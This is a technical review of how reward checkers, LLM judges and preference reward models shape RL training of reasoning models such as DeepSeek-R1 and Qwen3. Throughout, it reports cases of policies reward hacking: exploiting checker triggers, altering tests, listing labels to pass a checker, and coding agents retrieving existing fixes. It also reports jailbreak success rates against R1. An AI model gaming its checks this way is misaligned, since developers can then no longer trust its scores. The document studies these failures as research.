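Answer matchers mostly fail by being too strict. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example from MATH-500. Each of seven islands has treasure with probability 1/5, and the question asks for the probability that exactly four of them do. The answer key has 448/15625. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 0.028672, which is the same number, and the matcher marked it wrong. Over the 500 problems, the matcher rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

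*From Accuracy to Robustness* measures the problem on 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o labelled each response as correct or incorrect, and people who checked 1,000 of the labels mostly agreed with them. The researchers tested three popular rule-based checkers on responses from a strong reasoning model. More than 99 per cent of the answers each checker accepted were correct. But the checkers' average recall was only 86 per cent, meaning they rejected about one correct answer in seven. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four sets, recall fell to 78 per cent, and on a set of general science questions one checker's recall was only 47 per cent.

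Recall was also lower for stronger models, because they solve harder problems whose answers can be written in more ways. A rule that works well at the start of training may therefore reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

GRPO penalizes a correct answer if the rule rejects it. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, but the rule rejects one of them because of its notation. The three accepted answers have an advantage of +1.29, and the rejected one has −0.77, the same as the four wrong answers. Training then makes the rejected solution less likely, even though it is correct.

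*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors like these. In one audit, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference, so two labs that both report a "rule-based reward" can be training on quite different signals.

A policy can sometimes adapt to a rule's biases. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checker rejected correct answers in English, and the policy learned to answer in Chinese. Adapting is harder when the reference answer is a phrase that can be worded many ways. *TinyV* (2025) identifies natural language, in either the response or the reference answer, as the main cause of correct answers being rejected.

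### How much error can training tolerate?

Let $\rho^-$ be the share of correct answers that a checker rejects and $\rho^+$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A correct answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A perfect checker has a $J$ of 1. One that rejects 14 per cent of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.86, so the average signal is weaker but still rewards correct answers more than wrong ones. When $J$ is zero, correct and wrong answers get the same reward on average, and when it is below zero, the policy learns to prefer wrong answers.

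This calculation treats errors as random, and some models train surprisingly well despite them. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, which gives a $J$ of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30 per cent, so $J$ doesn't predict whether a given model will tolerate the noise.

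Wrongful acceptances can also do more harm than wrongful rejections. In a coding experiment, the policy scored 20.8 without errors. With $J$ fixed at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances.

Errors that depend on what the policy writes can be much worse. Researchers altered a checker for arithmetic problems so that it also rewarded wrong answers containing a particular trigger word. The policy learned to use the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under the original checker. With a different trigger, accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that an error does most harm when the policy can find and reproduce it. A developer can't tell whether the policy can do this from the checker's overall error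 rate alone.

### What happens when a model replaces the rule?

Replacing a strict rule with a language model judge can fix some errors, such as failing to recognise that 0.028672 and 448/15625 are equal, but it can also introduce others. On the same 500 problems where the rule made 52 errors, a language model judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. In one case it accepted an empty answer box.

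*From Accuracy to Robustness* tests a compromise in which a model checks only the answers that the rule has rejected. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems. With the rule alone, the policy averaged 55.0 per cent on six benchmarks. Adding DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as a second checker raised this to 57.3 per cent and lengthened training by about a quarter. The gap persisted with more training, so the rule's wrongful rejections seem to have slowed the policy's learning and somewhat lowered its final accuracy.

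The researchers then fine-tuned the small checker. On answers the rule had rejected, its recall rose from 49 to 62 per cent, and the share of its accepted answers that were correct rose from 68 to 73 per cent. But after about 450 steps the policy began to exploit this checker, as it also did on Skywork-OR1, and the policy's best average score was only 55.6 per cent.

To find out why, they tested a range of checkers on 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answers to 471 problems. The most effective kind fooled one mathematical model 77.9 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning had made the small checker more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to fool with some of these. The success rate of one kind rose from 21.7 to 35.0 per cent. Larger models were generally harder to fool, but not always.

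Checkers that gave a verdict without writing out any reasoning resisted misleading text much better. The researchers suggest that written reasoning gives such text a chance to influence the verdict. They trained a policy with one of the direct checkers, xVerify-3B, and the rewards stayed within 0.004 of those GPT-4o would have given. This is encouraging, but it was a single run with a 7-billion-parameter policy, and a stronger policy might find weaknesses that this one didn't.

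### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Rules that check only the final answer also reward lucky guesses and faulty arguments. Suppose 40 of 100 responses to a multiple-choice question reason correctly and the other 60 guess among four options. About 15 of the guesses will be right, so 27 per cent of the rewarded responses contain bad reasoning. With ten options, the figure is 13 per cent.

MiniMax rewrote multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones to make guessing harder. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) objects that this throws away the wrong options, which people often wrote to catch typical mistakes. It proposes designing better wrong options, so that when a policy makes a mistake, its result matches one of them and it doesn't have to guess.

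Rule-based rewards can also reinforce lucky answers to open questions, especially hard ones. GRPO gives its largest positive updates to rare successes, and on a very hard question a rare success may be an accident. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tests this by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time, using ten easy, ten medium and ten hard problems. Training on an easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. The model had failed each hard problem in all eight attempts. Training on some of these helped, but many reduced accuracy sharply, sometimes below the model's accuracy before this training.

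The researchers found that the rewarded responses to the harmful problems often contained no valid solution. In one geometry problem, the policy wrote only the answer, 40, without using any of the angles in the question. When they trained on larger sets, they got better results from easy and medium problems together than from the full dataset, which also included hard ones. This supports Qwen's decision to drop the hardest questions for Qwen2.5-Math, though the experiment used small models. DeepSeekMath-V2 addresses faulty reasoning differently, using a trained model to grade the whole proof.

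### Programs that pass the tests without solving the task

Test cases tend to be too lenient, as DeepSeek feared when it trained DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that increased the number of tests 80-fold in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Measured success rates fell by up to 28.9 per cent because the new tests caught mistakes the old ones had missed.

Tests for larger software projects have similar gaps. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examines tasks in which a model must fix a reported bug. It ran 873 solutions from the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model, and found that 19.4 per cent passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a situation described in the bug report. It also used a language model to search for incorrect fixes that would pass the tests, and found one for 28.5 per cent of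 the tasks it sampled from SWE-bench Verified.

More tests can catch wrong solutions that the existing tests accept, but 61.9 per cent of the tests that language models wrote for this purpose failed on the correct repair. Adding them unchecked would have replaced wrongful acceptances with wrongful rejections. The audit avoided this by first running every new test on a known correct solution, and it repaired 9 of 11 faulty tasks for $3.60.

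A gap in the tests doesn't always lead to hacking. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with the original tests of MBPP, another set of short programming problems. The tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on separate problems differed by only 0.20 points, and the tests didn't accept wrong solutions more often over 800 steps. The policy made mistakes that the tests missed, but it apparently didn't learn to make more of them.

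In a study of logic puzzles, the policy learned to exploit a rule-based reward. The task was to find a general rule that explains how cases are labelled, but the checker tested only whether the proposed rule gave the right labels, so a policy could pass by listing the labels case by case. After training with this reward, one model did so on up to 74 per cent of hard puzzles. In the training run, the reward and real performance began to diverge at about step 250, but a stricter checker prevented this.

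This is clear evidence that rule-based rewards can be hacked. The checker was a fixed program with no neural network to exploit, and it worked exactly as its designers had written it, but passing their test was easier than doing the task they had in mind.

Reward hacking is most severe when the model can alter the test itself. In one such experiment, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, hacked the test in 99.9 per cent of its responses and solved only 1.2 per cent of the problems. Another study found that models can learn to hack from the examples used to fine-tune them. Researchers fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2 per cent of which contained hacks. Two of the models, both from Qwen, then began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. DeepSeek and Qwen both start reinforcement learning from models trained on example solutions,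 so this result is a reason to filter those examples for hacks as well as for a passing score.

Coding agents can also be rewarded for finding an existing fix instead of working one out. Developers usually build the training task by copying the whole of a real software project and resetting it to a point before a fault was fixed. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) investigates agents that recover the real fix from this environment. Because the fix is correct, it passes even a perfect set of tests, and the reward reinforces searching for the answer. Better tests won't help unless the developer also removes the answer from the environment.

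Evidence about DeepSeek's own models is limited. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark of reward hacking with software tools in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the task in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. The survey calls this comparison suggestive. R1-Zero's rate could be higher because it was rewarded for passing checks over thousands of training steps, or because it had no SFT or training on general requests.

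### When random rewards work

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and deliberately replaced the correct reward with worse ones. The model started at 49.4 per cent on MATH-500. These are its gains after 300 steps:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
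| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: each response had a 50 per cent chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. They mostly failed to improve Meta's Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes lowered their scores. They also helped Qwen much less on AIME 2025, an exam held after the model's training data ended. Correct rewards did clearly better on that exam, while the alternatives changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

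Shao, Li and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code when solving problems. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65 per cent of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. These solutions were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for those without code. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to more than 90 per cent. Making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the scores of OLMo and Llama.

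That doesn't explain why a random reward would favour code. If most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalised ones are too, so correctness can't be the reason. Shao, Li and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping. With random rewards, a token is equally likely to have a positive or a negative advantage, so within the clipping limits the updates cancel out on average. Once a token's probability has risen past the upper limit, clipping removes the upward updates but keeps the downward ones. Once it has fallen below the lower limit, clipping removes the downward updates but keeps the upward ones.

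Clipping has a lopsided effect on tokens that are already likely. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token has a probability of 85 per cent, the upper limit is 102 per cent, so only the lower limit of 68 per cent can take effect. This leaves only the upward correction, so training tends to strengthen what the model already does most often. When the researchers removed clipping, the steady gains disappeared, and runs with different random seeds improved or got worse by chance.

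### Was Qwen remembering the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that these gains arose instead because Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. They gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 per cent of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8 per cent. Neither model did so for any of the LiveMathBench problems published in May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release.

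They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, each with 5 or 10 steps of calculation, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random ones produced unstable results with little or no gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. The comparison is flawed because the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers while the random one was either 0 or 1, but partial credit alone seems unlikely to explain such different results.

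Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that the effects of contamination and clipping can combine. If the model has memorised a solution, the solution's tokens are already very likely, and clipping favours very likely tokens.

Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, underestimate how well the models did before reinforcement learning. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much better without its official chat template, the standard text that surrounds a question. Much of the apparent improvement only brought the model up to the score it already got without the template.

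Neither contamination nor clipping fully explains the gains from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report such gains in Llama models too, and calculate that the clipping effect is too small to provide a useful learning signal. They find that clipping instead makes the policy more certain of its answers, which doesn't by itself improve them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that the result depends on what the starting model can already do with the information in the prompt. If the model is capable of useful behaviour, some random updates will reinforce that behaviour.

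The dispute is unresolved, and it affects how to interpret research on rule-based rewards. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. The ByteDance and MiniMax comparisons of GRPO variants also started from Qwen2.5. Contamination would help both variants in such a comparison, but one might still win because it retrieves known solutions sooner. This objection applies less to DeepSeek's own experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, because the model also improved on AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release.

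### Does training add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

DeepSeek raised this question itself in *DeepSeekMath*, where reinforcement learning made the most common answer right more often but didn't raise pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of K answers is right. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

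$$\text{pass@}K = 1-(1-p)^K$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time. Its average accuracy on a single attempt is 16 per cent, but with 256 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both, so its pass@256 is close to 100 per cent. If training raises its success rate to 90 per cent on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, single-attempt accuracy rises to 45 per cent while pass@256 falls to 50 per cent. The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but it can solve only one of the two problems.

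*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that on several mathematics benchmarks, the trained models beat the base models when K was small, but the base models overtook them when K reached the tens or hundreds. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise finds that current methods mostly preserve, rather than extend, the range of problems a base model can solve.

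The pass@K measure can count lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 23 per cent chance of hitting the right one in 256 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts a success only if the reasoning is also correct. By that standard, the trained models did better at every K. The correction is fair, but judging reasoning reliably is harder than checking an answer.

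Guessing can't explain why a trained model would solve problems that its base model never does. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found something close to this with their arithmetic problems, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average reward after training exceeded the untrained model's best reward in 16 attempts. The untrained model could already do the single steps accurately, and training seems to have taught it to chain them together. But 16 attempts is few compared with the hundreds in the other studies, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's average reward after training didn't exceed its untrained best in 16 attempts.

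The choice of training problems may matter more than the reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training stays within the base model's limits, because the model produces no correct answers to reinforce on problems just beyond them. It argues that developers can move those limits by adding outside structure, such as a sequence of problems that leads up to the hard ones. Zhipu did part of this when it switched to harder questions for GLM-4.5, but the model could already solve those questions on rare occasions.

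## Which human preferences did DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 still learn from?

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 both finished their training with learned rewards for requests that a program can't grade. DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Qwen trained a reward model for open-ended requests and used a language model to judge answers against a reference. R1 learned from human preferences mostly indirectly, because DeepSeek-V3 picked the better response in the comparisons used to train the helpfulness reward model.

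### Why a poem has no answer to match

One example in R1's SFT data is a poem about diving for treasure. It has two stanzas of four lines, and the last line reveals that the divers found tentacles. A program could count the lines, test the rhymes and look for the word "tentacles", but it couldn't tell whether the ending works as a surprise. A list of rhyming words that ended in "tentacles" would pass the same checks. Comparing a response with a stored poem wouldn't help either, because many poems could satisfy the request equally well.

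Good advice also depends on who is asking. Someone with a supportive manager might be right to tell them about a job search, but someone who could lose their job over it might not. Sensible advisers could also disagree about the same case. An outside researcher told Science News that people's reading preferences are an imperfect fit for reinforcement learning because they are subjective, while mathematics and code have answers that can be checked.

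For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek used human annotation to create SFT data and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps, according to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. It considers longer reinforcement learning on these tasks an open problem.

### R1's four training stages

DeepSeek alternated between SFT and reinforcement learning, and published scores for the model it had after each stage.

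| Stage | Starting model | Training | What selected or scored the responses | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | SFT on thousands of cold-start examples | Rules, then people | Dev1 |
| 2 | Dev1 | GRPO on reasoning problems | Rules for accuracy, format and language | Dev2 |
| 3 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | SFT on about 800,000 examples | Rules and DeepSeek-V3 for reasoning, people for some of the rest | Dev3 |
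| 4 | Dev3 | GRPO on reasoning and general requests | Rules, joined by reward models for the last 400 steps | DeepSeek-R1 |

*DeepSeek-R1* says that in the third stage, DeepSeek went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained it again on the new data. DeepSeek used the stage-two model, Dev2, only to supply solutions for that data. Wang and colleagues instead describe this stage as further training of Dev2.

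For the third stage, Dev2 generated several solutions to each reasoning problem and DeepSeek kept the correct ones. When rules couldn't check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 was given the reference answer, and it generated an analysis of the solution and labelled it correct or incorrect. A language model's judgment therefore affected R1's training before any reward model did, but only by filtering SFT examples.

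About 627,000 of the examples were reasoning problems. The other 178,000 covered writing, factual questions, role-play and similar requests, and DeepSeek took many of them from DeepSeek-V3's SFT data. These other examples made up 22 per cent of the total but about 6 per cent of the tokens, because they averaged 1,420 tokens while the mathematics examples averaged 6,094.

The SFT data also contained DeepSeek's own preferences about style. For general requests, DeepSeek wanted the reasoning to begin with the user's situation, including unstated needs, and to have short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting. In the cold-start data, it favoured reasoning in the first person. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 writes "I" more often. DeepSeek chose this style because users find it more engaging, but acknowledges that it may lead them to trust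 the model too much. R1 learned these preferences by imitation, without a reward for them.

### The helpfulness reward model

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on pairs of responses, each labeled with which response was better. DeepSeek-V3 generated the labels using the prompt format of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses to open-ended requests.

The prompt in the supplement tells the judge to answer the request itself before looking for mistakes in the two responses. The judge then considers whether each response is helpful, relevant, concise and, where the request calls for it, creative, and whether anything important is missing. It ends with one of five verdicts, ranging from the first response being significantly better, through a tie, to the second being significantly better.

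Language model judges can favour a response because of its position. DeepSeek therefore had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times, with the responses in random order each time. It averaged the results and kept only pairs with a score difference greater than 1. Suppose all four verdicts favour the same response, and "slightly better" counts as 1 and "significantly better" as 2. Four verdicts of "slightly better" average exactly 1, so DeepSeek would discard the pair. It would keep a pair with two verdicts of each kind, which average 1.5.

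Random order removes most of the position bias but not all of it. If two responses are equally good and the judge always rates the first one significantly better, the verdicts cancel out when each response comes first twice. But in one case out of eight, the same response comes first all four times, and the pair enters the training data with a meaningless label. Putting each response first exactly twice would avoid this.

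DeepSeek also kept the chosen and rejected responses similar in length across the whole dataset. This made the reward model less likely to learn to favor longer answers, a bias that MiniMax had to keep correcting.

The final set had 66,000 pairs. All the requests were for non-reasoning tasks and came from public datasets or from users who had agreed to share their data. Although people supplied the requests, DeepSeek-V3 chose the better response in each pair. People influenced those choices indirectly, through DeepSeek-V3's pretraining text, its SFT examples and its own reward model. But R1's helpfulness reward is still a model of another model's judgments, and it would pick up any error that DeepSeek-V3 made consistently across the four votes.

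Dropping the close pairs makes the labels more reliable, but it also means the reward model isn't trained on small differences. GRPO uses the model to score a group of responses from one policy, and many of these will be about equally good.

The reward model scores only the final answer because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with how the policy reasons. The score still affects the reasoning, because GRPO also applies the final answer's advantage to the reasoning that led to it.

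### The safety reward model

DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts, each paired with a model's response labeled "safe" or "unsafe". The labels follow DeepSeek's written safety guidelines, but DeepSeek doesn't specify whether people or a language model labeled the responses.

Labelling each response separately suits safety better than comparing pairs, because it can teach a reward model which responses are unacceptable. A comparison of two dangerous answers records only which one is less dangerous, so a model trained only on comparisons would have no way to learn that both are unacceptable.

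This reward model scores the whole response, including the reasoning. A user who can see the reasoning could find harmful instructions there even if the final answer is a refusal.

DeepSeek assigned every general request to either the helpfulness set, which had 66,000 requests for reinforcement learning, or the safety set, which had 12,000. Only the matching reward model scored the responses, so a response to a request in the safety set earned no reward for being useful. If a blunt refusal and a careful explanation of the risks are both safe, the safety score does little to favor the explanation.

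### Why the preference rewards lasted only 400 steps

In the last stage, the total reward was

$$R = R_{\mathrm{reasoning}} + R_{\mathrm{general}} + R_{\mathrm{language}}$$

The first term is the rule-based reward for reasoning problems. The second is for general requests and adds a reward for the correct format to the score from one of the two reward models. The third applies to both kinds of request and rewards reasoning in the right language. For example, a poem is scored with the second and third terms, and a solution to a mathematics problem with the first and third.

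The stage ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek added general requests and the reward models only for the last 400, because it had found that more steps with the preference reward might lead to reward hacking. Its published evidence is the graph showing helpfulness scores rising while Codeforces accuracy falls, a pattern that could have other explanations.

DeepSeek kept most settings from the earlier reasoning stage but made sampling less random, because the earlier setting produced incoherent text in this stage. The earlier stage used 32 questions per step and 16 responses to each. If those numbers stayed the same, the last 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions, about a sixth of the 78,000 general requests available. The reward models would have scored at most about 205,000 responses, compared with about 5.3 million scored by rules for R1-Zero.

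Wang and colleagues give another reason for leaving preferences until the end. They argue that the rules protected the model's reasoning while it was fragile, and that preference rewards became feasible only after the second and third stages had made it reliable. This is plausible, but testing it would require a comparison run that introduced preference rewards earlier.

### Chat, mathematics and code scores after each stage

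DeepSeek measured performance on open-ended requests with AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. In both, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo compared pairs of responses. DeepSeek gave it only the final answers, to limit the influence of response length on its comparisons.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
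| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval (format instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |

The changes from Dev1 to Dev2 and from Dev3 to R1 are the easiest to interpret, because each compares a model before and after a single stage of reinforcement learning. From Dev1 to Dev2, training on reasoning tasks with rule-based rewards raised AIME accuracy by 15.0 points and LiveCodeBench by 6.0, while AlpacaEval rose by 5.7 and Arena-Hard fell by 3.8. From Dev3 to R1, the last stage, AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points and Arena-Hard by 16.7. AIME and LiveCodeBench rose by less than 2 points each in that stage,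 although the Codeforces rating rose by 283.

The reward models probably account for most of the improvement on open-ended requests. They were used in fewer than a quarter of the last stage's steps, but the earlier round of rule-based training had barely improved scores on these benchmarks. Scores from step 1,300, just before the preference rewards began, would confirm or refute this.

SFT made a comparable difference. Dev1 scored 25.4 points higher than R1-Zero on AlpacaEval, with only thousands of cold-start examples. Apparently, a small number of good examples can greatly improve a model that has learned to solve problems but writes unreadable answers.

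The table also shows where R1 lost some of its reasoning ability. R1-Zero still scores 9.3 points higher than R1 on CNMO and 4.3 points higher on GPQA Diamond. The loss began in the first stage, when Dev1 scored 30 points lower than R1-Zero on CNMO, and the later stages recovered about two-thirds of that. The preference stage didn't reduce accuracy on any mathematics or coding benchmark that DeepSeek reports. Its clearest drop was on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, where accuracy fell from 66.9 to 63.7 per cent.

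The Arena-Hard gain should be read with some caution because DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on verdicts that used Arena-Hard's prompt format and then tested R1 on Arena-Hard. The two judges were different models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 Turbo, but they may share biases that people don't have. Better evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit their own requests to two anonymous models and vote for the response they prefer. On 24 January 2025, R1 tied for first place with OpenAI's o1 and an experimental version of Google's Gemini in the ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. People therefore did like R1's responses, but these votes covered every kind of request, including mathematics and code, and compared only finished models.

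### R1's safety with and without a filter

DeepSeek tested R1's safety with 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, on subjects such as discrimination, crime, physical harm and professional ethics. GPT-4o labelled each response as safe, unsafe or a refusal. In a sample, its labels matched human labels more than 95 per cent of the time. DeepSeek then combined the questions with jailbreaks, instructions meant to trick a model into ignoring its safety training.

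| Model | Unsafe responses | Unsafe responses with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |

The filter in DeepSeek's online service checks each user's message for words on a list. If it finds one, DeepSeek-V3 reviews the exchange against 11 safety standards and can have the response withdrawn. With the filter on, R1 refused 87.3 per cent of jailbreak requests. People who download R1 and run it themselves don't have this protection unless they add their own filter. The scores for the OpenAI and Anthropic models include the effect of any filters those companies use, so they aren't directly comparable with the scores for DeepSeek's models without a filter.

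Without the filter, R1 gave more unsafe responses than DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek had trained R1 with a safety reward model. The reward model may still have helped, but DeepSeek gives safety results only for the finished model, so the effect of the last stage on safety is unknown. DeepSeek warns that better reasoning makes dangerous plans more practical, so R1 may have done worse than V3 because its reasoning made its harmful answers more detailed.

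R1's results on HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, suggest that its reasoning remained a weak point even though the safety reward model had scored it. Without the filter, R1 scored 58.0 per cent with its reasoning hidden and 35.0 per cent with its reasoning included, where higher is safer. DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench results to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics.

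### Qwen3's three general rewards

Qwen3's last training stage covered more than 20 kinds of task, each with its own scoring criteria. Some were open-ended requests, for which Qwen wanted helpful, engaging and natural responses. Others involved following instructions, keeping to a format, using software tools or answering from supplied documents. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes three types of reward for these tasks.

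| Reward | What gives the score | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | A program | Instructions and formats that a program can check |
| Model-based with a reference answer | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Questions with a known answer that people can word in many ways |
| Model-based without a reference answer | A reward model trained on human preferences | Open-ended requests |

Rules can check, for instance, whether a response has the requested length or whether the policy reasons before answering only when the user has asked it to. For tool use, the policy calls real tools over several turns and gets feedback from the results of those calls.

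For the second type, Qwen's judge model scores the response against a reference answer, much as DeepSeek-V3's reward model did for some questions. This doesn't require a general standard for what makes a good answer, so the reward depends much less on human preferences than the third type does.

The third type is closest to InstructGPT's reward model. It needs no reference answer, so it can score almost any request. Qwen says it trained this reward model on human preference data, a more direct source than DeepSeek-V3's judgments, but doesn't say how many comparisons it used or who made them. For Qwen2.5, both people and automated systems labelled the pairs.

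The Qwen3 Technical Report describes no limit on preference rewards like DeepSeek's 400-step limit. Its account of this stage mentions reward hacking only as a problem that well-designed rules prevent, so it is unclear whether Qwen's reward model also led to reward hacking.

In the finished Qwen3 models, scores for chat and reasoning are only loosely connected. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 95.6 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of user preferences, when it reasoned first and 96.1 when it answered directly. Those scores barely reflected its loss of accuracy in competition mathematics, where its AIME 2024 score fell by more than half without reasoning, from 85.7 to 40.1 per cent.

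The general stage doesn't seem to have reduced the largest model's AIME score. Its accuracy was 85.1 per cent after the reasoning stage and 85.7 per cent after the two later stages. But this is only one benchmark, with 30 problems, and a gain in one of those later stages could have hidden a loss in the other. The same may also not be true of Qwen3-32B, a smaller model that went through the same four stages and may have had less capacity to learn new tasks without losing old skills.

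## How are judge models and rubrics replacing the single-score reward model?

The reward models that DeepSeek trained for R1 produced only a single score for each response. DeepSeek and Moonshot have since turned to generative reward models, which write an assessment before giving a score, often using a rubric (a written list of criteria). DeepSeek trained its 2026 V4 models without any single-score reward models. But the new judges are also trained neural networks, and there is little public evidence that they are harder to exploit.

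### A judge that writes its own criteria

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge for general requests. Given a request and one or more responses, it first writes principles, which are the criteria that matter for that request. It then writes a critique of the responses and scores each one with a whole number from 1 to 10.

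In one example, a student asked for a review of behavioural neuroscience with plenty of analogies. DeepSeek-GRM gave 30 per cent of the weight to the depth of the analogies, 30 per cent to coverage of the subject, and 20 per cent each to clarity and appeal. It scored the first response 8 and the second 9, matching the known preference. A single-score reward model that the team built for comparison scored the first higher.

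Liu and colleagues first tested whether written principles help a judge. When GPT-4o wrote its own principles and judged by them, its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons hardly changed, from 76.1 to 75.9 per cent. When the team kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts, accuracy rose to 77.8 per cent. Google's open model Gemma-2-27B gained more, rising from 59.1 per cent to 64.0 with its own principles and 68.0 with the filtered ones. The experiment shows that good principles can help a judge, but because the filter relied on knowing the correct verdicts, it does not show that a judge can find those principles unaided. The team therefore trained a judge to write good principles.

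### How a rule trains the judge

The first stage was rejection sampling. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote three judgments of each set of responses. The team discarded judgments that didn't give the known best response the highest score, and dropped sets as too easy if the model judged them correctly all three times. For some sets, the team told the model in advance which response was best. This produced more correct verdicts, but the model sometimes skipped assessing the responses, especially on reasoning problems. The team then fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B on 186,000 judgments and about a million general instruction examples.

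The second stage is GRPO with a rule-based reward. The judge writes four judgments of the same responses, and each one earns

$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the preferred response gets the highest score} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A tie for first place counts as a failure. If only one of the four judgments is right, training reinforces the criteria and critique that led to it.

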